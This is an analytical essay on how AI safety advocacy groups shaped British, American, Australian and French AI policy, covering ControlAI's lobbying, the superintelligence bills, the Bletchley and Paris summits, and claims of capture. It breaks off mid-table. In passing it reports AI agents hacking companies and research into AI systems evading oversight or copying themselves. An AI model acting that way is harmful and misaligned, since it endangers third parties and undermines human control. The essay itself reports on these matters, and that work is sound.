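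A policy organisation has more influence with a seat on an official expert group than without one, because members write the group's advice. Belfield describes the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, civil society and industry. They produced ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and Margrethe Vestager, the responsible commissioner, strongly indicated that EU regulation would build on their work.

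Side events cost more than consultations because the organiser pays for a venue and travel, and they take months to plan. An official who attends gets a platform and can quickly meet people who are otherwise scattered across several countries. The organiser gets contacts and perhaps press coverage. When these events fail, it is usually because the audience already agrees and no official present can act on the discussion.

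Good timing can help a policy organisation influence a government. On 7 September 2026, the day before an MP introduced ControlAI's bill, researchers and lawmakers held an event in Parliament. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers wanted licences for advanced AI, safeguards in a cyber security bill and a legal footing for the AI Security Institute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a possible disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. His audience was small, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish account of TIME magazine's report on the bill. But TIME's readers learned of the warning and the bill together, which probably helped more than a larger audience at the event would have.

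### Briefing legislators: ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI briefs legislators individually and asks each to sign a public statement. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, mentions experts' warnings of extinction, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. According to the group's own account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a signature is a verifiable sign that a politician understands the problem and wants others to know it. Politicians who worry about AI in private may fear that colleagues would find the worry odd, and a list of signatories helps to remove that fear.

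The most complete figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and about three of its 9 to 15 staff worked on the outreach. Of the politicians who were not supporters before a meeting, roughly 48.5% signed on as supporters.

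Lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year with three to five people on parliamentary work. Lgonza also dates the start of ControlAI's campaign to December 2024, but ControlAI says it had been briefing parliamentarians since September. In ControlAI's favour, a referendum was already a familiar and popular idea in 2011, whereas hardly any legislator anywhere had signed anything about extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign.

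MPs also risk little by signing. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as a campaign supporter pointed out in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign without contradicting party policy, even if the talk of extinction went well beyond the manifesto.

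If lobbying is a subsidy, as Hall and Deardorff argue, ControlAI should mostly find politicians who already agree and help them to do more. If experts change what politicians want, as Haas argues, politicians should change their minds in these meetings, and more readily when the experts are united. The 48.5% figure suggests persuasion, but politicians who accept a meeting about extinction from AI were probably, in some cases, half convinced already. A fair test would need to measure their opinions beforehand and follow similar politicians whom nobody briefed.

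The work that followed the signatures looks much more like subsidy. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with ControlAI's input. A cross-party group of MPs tabled it in March 2026, with eleven co-sponsors. It would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

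### The two superintelligence bills

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it, as the organisation itself, the law firm Pinsent Masons and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) all say. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain, let the state monitor and restrict its "precursors", and commit the government to seeking an international ban.

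In America, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would introduce a similar measure (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office). They unveiled the bill on 23 September. ControlAI's role in this bill is harder to establish. According to Mynet's account of the TIME report, the group advised on the bill but did not write it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says only that the group shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties.

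The American bill differs from ControlAI's draft in ways that suggest its sponsors made their own choices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Miotti argues that slowing AI down in general would do nothing to prevent extinction, and says ControlAI's draft would leave other AI development alone.

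The definitions of superintelligence also differ. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the relevant human authorities. The American definition also covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which could include many systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

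ControlAI's help also gave opponents something to criticise. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) complained that key elements of the American bill came from London and that the sponsors had not at first disclosed this. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted the whole bill, which goes beyond the evidence either outlet offered. Both outlets are partisan, but early disclosure would have given them much less to criticise.

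Neither bill had much chance of becoming law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech and seldom leads to legislation. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers did not rule out narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Miotti told TIME that a first introduction is only a beginning, which is a reasonable defence if later versions get further.

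### Holding a government to an earlier promise

A summit declaration gives campaigners a text that a government has already accepted, so they can ask why it hasn't acted instead of arguing from scratch. Sympathetic officials can cite the declaration too. This approach requires little beyond patience and good records, but it fails when the wording is vague or when a new government isn't committed to its predecessor's promises.

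Australia is a fairly encouraging case. In May 2024 it joined nine other countries and the EU in the Seoul Declaration, which supported participants' efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and similar bodies. Although Australia had no AI safety institute of its own, it became a founding member of the international network of these institutes in November 2024.

Good Ancestors coordinates the campaign Australians for AI Safety. In an open letter before the 2025 federal election, the campaign asked the government to deliver on its commitments by creating an institute, and to pass an AI Act with mandatory safeguards. The letter overstated the commitment made in Seoul, which was to support efforts to create institutes rather than to build one. The request was still awkward for the government, because it belonged to a network of institutes without having its own.

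On 25 November 2025, eighteen months after the Seoul summit, the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute that would open in early 2026. Its National AI Plan, published a week later, gave the institute A$29.9 million. The plan relied mainly on existing laws and did not include the AI Act.

The government therefore adopted the cheaper and less contentious of Good Ancestors' two requests. The order of events is consistent with Good Ancestors having helped, but ministers had other reasons to act, including the example of allied countries, and might have created an institute anyway. The case is better evidence that a summit text can keep a request on the agenda for a year and a half than that any one organisation secured the result.

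Campaigners can use companies' promises in the same way. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. The letter could embarrass the company but could not force it to change its practices.

### Working inside government or campaigning in public

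The argument for working inside is that it gives policy organisations access to the officials who decide what a safety institute tests, whom it hires and what companies must show it, usually without public debate. AI companies already have access. Lgonza counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with almost nine industry voices for every one from elsewhere. None were with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, but if safety organisations stay outside, ministers will hear about the technology mainly from the companies that sell it.

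Insiders can't easily criticise a minister whose invitations they need, and they have little to offer once a minister stops caring about safety. For such periods, Whittlestone suggests developing proposals that also serve the government's other aims, such as preparing for a major cyber attack, but she warns against disguising safety policies as something else. Proposals that serve these other aims can protect an institute's budget, but they are unlikely to produce a law that the government doesn't want.

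Public campaigning has the better record on laws, at least in one British case. From 2005, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 allied organisations, and the public had already heard of climate change. ControlAI has a much smaller base. Its British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures.

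Campaigning also makes enemies, and a demand simple enough to draw a crowd may be hard to write into law, as the argument over the American bill's definition shows. A single organisation will struggle to denounce a minister publicly while advising her officials. Separate groups can divide these roles, and a demand for a ban may even make a licensing scheme look moderate. The British government's interest in narrower measures after it rejected Sobel's bill is consistent with this, although ministers may already have been considering them.

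## How did extreme risks from AI come to dominate Britain's 2023 summit?

In March 2023 the British government set out its AI policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles, and saw no need yet for a new law. The paper barely mentioned existential risk, the chance that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Seven months later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was asking foreign governments to agree that AI could do catastrophic harm. Policy organisations had spent much of that time advising his officials, and critics concluded that a small movement had taken over the policy. The order of events makes it unlikely that these organisations brought about the summit, but more plausible that they shaped its agenda.

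### From the white paper to Bletchley

A week before the white paper came out, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In April the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In May Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street to discuss AI with Sunak (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Days later all three signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised it.

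Sunak announced the summit in early June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and legislators had only begun to think about chatbots. Later that month the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the Financial Times asking companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI", so ministers knew which risks he was likely to study.

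A summit on "AI safety" could have covered biased hiring software or faked images as easily as human extinction. The government narrowed the subject over the summer. At the start of September it published objectives that were nearly all about frontier AI, and on 7 September Hogarth's team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained that it took the new name because more capable systems might increase cyber attacks and biological threats.

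The same report listed the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers known for their concern about extreme risks. Three came from the national security side of government, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

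Sunak took up the theme himself in October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that he wanted other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". In a speech a week later, he warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". But he added, as quoted in *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The Bletchley Declaration largely adopted his wording, referring to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though not to extinction.

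The summit also produced a permanent AI Safety Institute to succeed the taskforce, an agreement that governments would test companies' models, a scientific report led by Bengio and a promise of further summits. Two weeks earlier, these results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* for the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

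Extreme risks dominated the summit's official programme more than its conversations. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, written for the Blavatnik School of Government by Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes three camps he found on the first day. "Doomers" feared extinction, while optimists, with Meta prominent among them, thought the dangers were modest. "Securo-pragmatists", himself included, saw a series of separate and manageable problems, from disinformation to biological weapons. He said the doomers dominated some discussions but by no means all. Gill noted that prime-time news, meanwhile, was mostly about driverless cars and possible cures for cancer.

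### What the policy organisations did that year

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a small London think tank that works on extreme risks from AI, biology and other sources. It had approached the government about AI before the release of ChatGPT. CLTR's *Our Work* lists a submission on computing power in August 2022 and AI policy proposals that September. CLTR later worked with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. In August 2023 CETaS and CLTR (2023) published a guide to AI risk for British policymakers, though it isn't mainly about extinction. According to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), the guide sorts risks by when they arise: while developers design, train and test a system, when people first use it, or as it spreads through society over the longer term.

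The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also worked with officials directly. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico Europe that CLTR was arranging a one-day-a-week secondment and had presented a paper on regulating frontier models to No 10. After the summit, CLTR confirmed in *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* that Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, had joined the technology department for a day a week to advise on regulation. CLTR also said that it had contributed to and reviewed parts of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a government document describing nine practices that AI companies could adopt. Its input concerned how companies report on their models, share information and govern risk.

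This is among the better evidence of influence in the British case, because CLTR names a document and says which subjects it worked on. But nobody has published the drafts, so we cannot tell whether officials would have written much the same thing without CLTR's help. The secondment is weaker evidence, because Whittlestone's job was to advise on future regulation, and Politico described the secondment as still being arranged after the government had published the summit's objectives.

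The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based in Oxford, did similar work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists memos to British policymakers, secondments to the technology department, a blog post on what the summit should aim for and remarks at the summit. GovAI also surveyed AI experts in companies, universities and civil society about good safety practice, found wide agreement and sent the results to policymakers in Britain and the EU. "In many ways, this was the moment we had spent years preparing for," GovAI wrote in the report, which resembles the way Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs prepare for an opportunity to influence policy.

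Several GovAI researchers also helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023. It defined frontier models by their potential for severe harm to public safety. It proposed that governments set safety standards for developers of these models, require them to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Jess Whittlestone's GovAI profile lists the paper among her publications and describes her as a GovAI affiliate, so CLTR and GovAI were not independent of each other. Other authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Within two months the government had put "frontier" into the taskforce's name and the summit's objectives. The paper probably helped to spread the term, but so did the companies' Frontier Model Forum, which also began in July.

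The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's large policy organisation, cared more about state capacity and growth than about extinction. Among many other proposals, its *A New National Purpose* recommended dissolving the AI Council, an advisory body, and having the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. By September Hogarth was reporting jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. This closely matched the recommendation, but Sunak had just announced an AI summit and might well have wanted the taskforce reporting to him anyway.

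All these groups benefited from how little the government knew about frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived in June, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher who specialised in it, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his PhD in April to join, and Hogarth credits him with materially influencing much of Britain's later work on frontier safety. Eleven weeks after he arrived, Hogarth's team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier research. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October and counted 11 partner organisations. The new staff came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Few people had this expertise, and many of those who did already worried about extreme risks.

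### The charge of capture

Clarke's investigation in Politico connected these people and organisations to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them give priority to preventing human extinction. The taskforce had just named its first four partners: ARC Evals, which later became METR; Trail of Bits, a cyber security firm; the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders joined the taskforce on secondment; and the Center for AI Safety. Politico reported that three of the four had funders linked to effective altruism.

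GovAI had even closer links to the movement. Its report lists Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date, and until 2024 its legal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a charity at the movement's centre. Critics could reasonably ask whether a handful of donors had paid for the research, the researchers and some of the officials who read it. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) went further, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from Silicon Valley billionaires.

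A separate accusation was regulatory capture by AI companies, which usually means that a public body comes to serve the firms it should be supervising. Strict rules for frontier models could protect the leading companies by making it expensive for smaller rivals to catch up, and talk of future catastrophe could distract from what the companies' products were already doing. Martin listed regulatory capture among the main challenges left over from Bletchley.

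The safety organisations had real ties to these companies:

- CLTR, GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had answered a government review of computing power together with OpenAI, as recorded in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Joint response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*.
- GovAI's head of partnerships left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Its former fellows had taken jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute.
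- Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main donors to work on extreme risks, had been early investors in Anthropic.
- Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the taskforce. She later became the prime minister's AI adviser.

Digital-rights groups, unions and researchers on discrimination had much less access. None of the advisory board's first seven members worked mainly on privacy, employment or unequal treatment. Even Gill's sympathetic article, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, noted criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" and doom-laden focus. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity and had left the people most affected by AI at the margins.

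Martin gave the best argument that the focus on extreme risks mattered. He argued that ten or twenty years earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and put effort into a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent. Meanwhile, criminals and hostile states used ordinary software flaws to steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that AI policy would repeat the mistake, because governments have limited capacity.

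### How far the replies answer it

The government denied the charge. Part of its defence is in the taskforce's progress report, which says appointees had to follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving. Companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and Hogarth argued that someone neutral had to test them or the companies would be "marking their own homework". These are reasonable answers to the worry about companies, but they don't address the worry about a movement, because conflict-of-interest rules cover money and jobs, and someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone can have no interest to declare.

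CLTR's position is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was working for the industry. After the summit it asked governments to tell companies what safe development should look like, "rather than looking to them too much for the answers". It also wanted Britain to involve a wider range of civil society groups in scrutinising companies. Its staff had attended the AI Fringe, a week of events meant to bring in people and subjects missing from Bletchley, and reported more agreement than disagreement there about risks and policies. They also reported claims made at the Fringe that technology companies had driven the summit's narrow focus to control the debate about regulation. However, CLTR lost little by asking ministers to hear from others, because it already had a desk in the department.

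Open Philanthropy made its priorities public. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* lists a later grant to CLTR under risks from advanced AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. The money was for general support, so CLTR could decide how to spend it. That weakens the suggestion that a donor bought particular advice, though choosing whom to fund is also a form of influence, as with the Horizon fellowships.

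The summit may also have set back work on present harms less than the critics thought. *After the Summit* (2023), an academic commentary, points out that other bodies were already working together on nearer risks, whereas no other forum seemed likely to produce shared knowledge of long-term risks. This argument is fair for international talks but less convincing for Britain, where the taskforce was recruiting mainly to work on extreme risks.

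The lack of legislation is better evidence against capture. GovAI's researchers and CLTR both wanted binding rules for frontier developers, and Sunak didn't introduce any. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said in the October speech, as the New Statesman reported. If the safety organisations had captured the government, they would presumably have got the measure they cared about most. They got an institute, a report and a vocabulary, none of which required companies to do anything. The companies' critics can fairly reply that this outcome suited the industry best.

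### What else could explain it?

Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, attributed the shift to events in the world rather than a change in the lobbying. He belongs to the same circle of researchers, so he has a stake in the argument, but the timing supports his view. CLTR and its allies had been saying similar things for years with little effect on the white paper. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, officials wanted to hear about AI from anyone who understood it.

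ChatGPT and press coverage explain why AI drew attention better than they explain why Britain focused on frontier AI. The United States and the EU had the same chatbots and the same headlines. That autumn, the White House issued an executive order on a wide range of AI risks, and the EU continued to negotiate a law covering many uses of AI. According to Martin, Kamala Harris, then vice-president, told her audience in Britain that America's concern was practical protection against risks. Something more particular to Britain must have led its government to focus on frontier AI.

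One possible explanation is the influence of company leaders. Sunak met three of them in May and announced the summit two weeks later, and many of his warnings echoed theirs. A prime minister is more likely to be alarmed by the people building a technology than by a think tank. However, the companies disagreed with one another, as Meta's campaign for optimism at Bletchley showed. A non-profit also produced the statement on extinction that the three executives signed. Policy organisations had influenced what company leaders said in public, so it is difficult to treat the two groups as rival explanations.

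Sunak also had his own reasons to favour frontier AI as the subject. He wanted large AI companies to open their European headquarters in Britain, and he thought light regulation would attract them. Gill believed he was thinking about his legacy and perhaps about a future in Silicon Valley. In 2025 Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give the pay to charity, though this proves little about his motives in 2023. Frontier AI involved few countries and companies, no other forum had taken it on, and Britain had Google DeepMind and several of the research centres that specialised in it. The subject also let him lead the world on safety without passing a law at home. A summit on discrimination or workers' rights would have raised awkward questions about his own government's policy.

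The most likely account combines these explanations. The new chatbots created demand for a policy, company leaders made extreme risks a respectable concern, and Sunak saw an opportunity. The policy organisations then supplied much of what a small and inexperienced team needed to fill a two-day programme: a definition of the problem, a list of safety practices, tests, and people who could start work immediately. The organisations probably had little effect on whether Britain held a summit but a considerable effect on its content, especially between June and September.

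### What lasted, and what never came

The institute still exists, now as the AI Security Institute, and Hogarth still chairs it. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh is a GovAI fellow, so the praise comes partly from within the same circle, but the access is good evidence that companies take the institute seriously.

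The institute's change of name in February 2025 looked like a retreat. Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain was following American priorities and that the institute now deals only with security. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and dropped references to unequal outcomes. Britain and the United States also tried to rename the international network of institutes, but the other members refused.

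Her description of the research seems too strong. The institute's current list includes the extreme risks that worried people in 2023: alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control of systems that don't, and the ability of AI to copy itself or evade oversight. Bias, fairness and free expression suffered more from the change of name. The institute's later history partly supports critics who feared that the summit's focus on catastrophe would push present harms out of government, although the immediate cause was political change in Washington and London rather than anything the safety organisations asked for.

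The scientific report has also continued, with support from the British technology department.

Legislation has not followed. After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers planned to meet its manifesto promise with a narrow bill that would have made companies submit models to the institute for testing. They postponed it in 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, then talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue that had set musicians and other artists against the government. By September 2025 there was neither a bill nor a consultation. The institute still had no statutory powers, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken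 AI policy* pointed out, although about three-quarters of the public wanted it to have them.

The delay arose because Labour increasingly saw AI as a source of growth, not because CLTR lacked access. In spring 2024 CLTR was still advising several teams in the technology department on frontier regulation and preparing a brief on how developers should manage risk. Shearer and Davies (2026) describe Labour's early approach as "bullish and deferential", combining ambitions for home-grown companies with humility towards the existing giants.

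### Burnham changes his mind

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his main priorities were public services and the cost of living. Mondaq reported no movement on an AI bill under him in the early autumn, even after AI agents had hacked into outside companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider reporting rules for serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo, public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on AI and society, criticised the plan in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said it contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

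Burnham's own position changed within days in late November. A cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. The institute also wrote to him. It believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point and that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement.

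He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Britain will also put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and will seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims for an international agreement, and Donald Trump has already dismissed the need for such guardrails, so it may be some time before any of them binds British companies and their American rivals.

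Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) thought the attack and the letter had together changed Burnham's mind. Nobody can say how much the letter would have achieved without the attack, but the warning came from civil servants in a body that hadn't existed before 2023, and it reached a prime minister who had shown little interest in the subject. Burnham also spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before he addressed the committee, so company leaders have kept the access they had under Sunak, but a prime minister can now check what they say with his own officials, who have tested the companies' models.

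## Why did safety organisations get less from the Paris summit?

France had doubts about the Bletchley summit's focus on extreme risks well before hosting its own summit. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit, had earlier co-chaired a government commission on AI, which reported in March 2024. Its members largely dismissed extreme risks as hype, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Safety organisations therefore had to win over an organiser who had already publicly rejected their main concern.

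### What France wanted

The French commission worried that fear of AI would end up protecting American companies. Pouget gives the example of a US executive order that required American computing providers to report to their government when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models. The US government justified the rule by citing the risks of such models, but the commission saw it as an attempt to slow down foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. The commission was more concerned about a few companies controlling AI, disruption to jobs and the loss of languages and cultures.

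The commission's members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Mistral was France's best hope of competing with American developers. It released many of its models openly, so anyone could download and adapt them. Macron saw openness as a way to avoid depending on the United States or China, but people worried about extreme risks saw it as a problem, because a developer can't recall an open model or see what people do with it.

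France had been the first country to propose that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, according to Institut Montaigne's *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (April 2023). Mensch and two colleagues founded Mistral that month. By the end of the year, France was trying to weaken the Act's rules for powerful models and, in Pouget's account, almost stopped the whole law from passing. The timing is consistent with Mistral's influence, though the company probably wasn't the only reason for the change.

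Macron also wanted the summit to attract investors, and warnings about human extinction would have fitted poorly with that aim. On the eve of the meeting, he announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, much of it foreign money for data centres.

The new name, AI Action Summit, matched these aims, though South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the title. France divided the programme into five tracks: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became one part of the track on trust.

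### What the organisations did before February 2025

Institut Montaigne, a large Paris think tank, was the first of these organisations to offer the government a plan. Its paper, published in April 2023, the month Britain announced its AI taskforce, contained ten proposals. One was a €100 million public research project on safe general-purpose AI, modelled on DARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk defence research. Others would have had a future AI regulator test new systems with LNE, the national testing laboratory, before they went on sale, and keep a database of AI safety incidents. Institut Montaigne argued that Europe had fallen too far behind to catch up easily and that safety was its best way to stand out. This argument gave French ministers a commercial reason to act, which many safety organisations do not offer.

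The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is much younger. It grew out of ML4Good, a series of ten-day courses in technical AI safety, and began work in March 2024. Shortly before the summit, it had eight employees and three freelancers. Its funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which both support work on extreme risks. Milo Rignell, who wrote the Institut Montaigne paper, sat on CeSIA's first board.

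CeSIA tried to reach officials, researchers and the public. It held round tables with Mistral, the OECD and several French regulators, and taught AI safety at two leading universities. It also advised YouTubers, one of whose videos drew more than three million views in a month. In meetings about AI risks, its staff preferred to show past failures rather than discuss theory. In one research project, they tested software meant to detect attempts to misuse a chatbot, and every product did badly on at least one set of attacks. Officials could use this finding whatever they thought about extinction risk. But CeSIA's concern about open models put it directly at odds with French industrial policy.

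The Future of Life Institute assigned one employee, Imane Bello, to lead its work on the summit. The institute held monthly breakfasts on AI safety in Paris and, with CeSIA and others, a symposium at the Sorbonne where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke. It sent the organisers interim recommendations in November 2024 and published the final version, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), on 6 February 2025. Bello grouped the main aims under Macron's own headings of science, solutions and standards, and reminded him that France had given the world the metric system.

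The document was rather long for a busy host, with 34 recommendations to seven audiences as well as suggestions for the programme. Bello wanted a session on loss of control, a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, and a joint test of one model by two countries' safety institutes. She also asked France to get companies to publish their safety frameworks well before the summit, to name future hosts, and to set red lines for five kinds of risk.

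GovAI asked for less. In January 2025 it published three criteria for judging the summit, set out by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*:

- agreement on how the series would continue, including its schedule, scope and choice of hosts;
- senior participation from the United States and China;
- evidence of progress on earlier promises, especially the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes.

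They thought that protecting existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, since demanding too much could drive governments away during the change of US administration. GovAI had also tried to influence companies directly. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute held a conference where developers gave detailed updates on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

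The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wanted governments to agree on the risk thresholds that the Seoul commitments had left to companies. Governments already set such limits internationally for aviation and nuclear power. In CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan proposed interim thresholds for AI that experts would revise as the science improved. These would be based on both the computing power used to train a model and the model's dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological agents, copying itself or rewriting its own code. Countries needed to agree because their existing computing thresholds differed. The EU's was 10²⁵ calculations, and the American one was ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

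CFG also wanted every participating country to create an AI regulator by the end of 2025. As an incentive for governments and companies, it proposed that once a country with adequate rules had declared a model low-risk, other countries could admit it without checking it again. CFG presented its proposals as the "concrete actions" that Bouverot had said she wanted instead of more voluntary promises.

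The Future Society helped run the summit's official consultation, which gathered the views of more than 10,000 citizens and about 200 expert organisations. CeSIA contributed, and counted eleven citations of its work in the final report to the organisers. The experts called for independent third-party checks on AI systems, and Bello cited this when she asked France to press companies for them. The organisers had asked for this advice but did not have to follow it.

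### What they asked for and what they got

The table compares seven of these requests with the final statement and with what France itself did. It covers only requests specific enough to check.

| Request | Made by | In the Paris statement | In French policy and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on international risk thresholds, beginning with interim ones | CFG | Not met. The text contains no thresholds. | Not met. France relies on the EU's AI Act, whose computing limit is older than the summit. |
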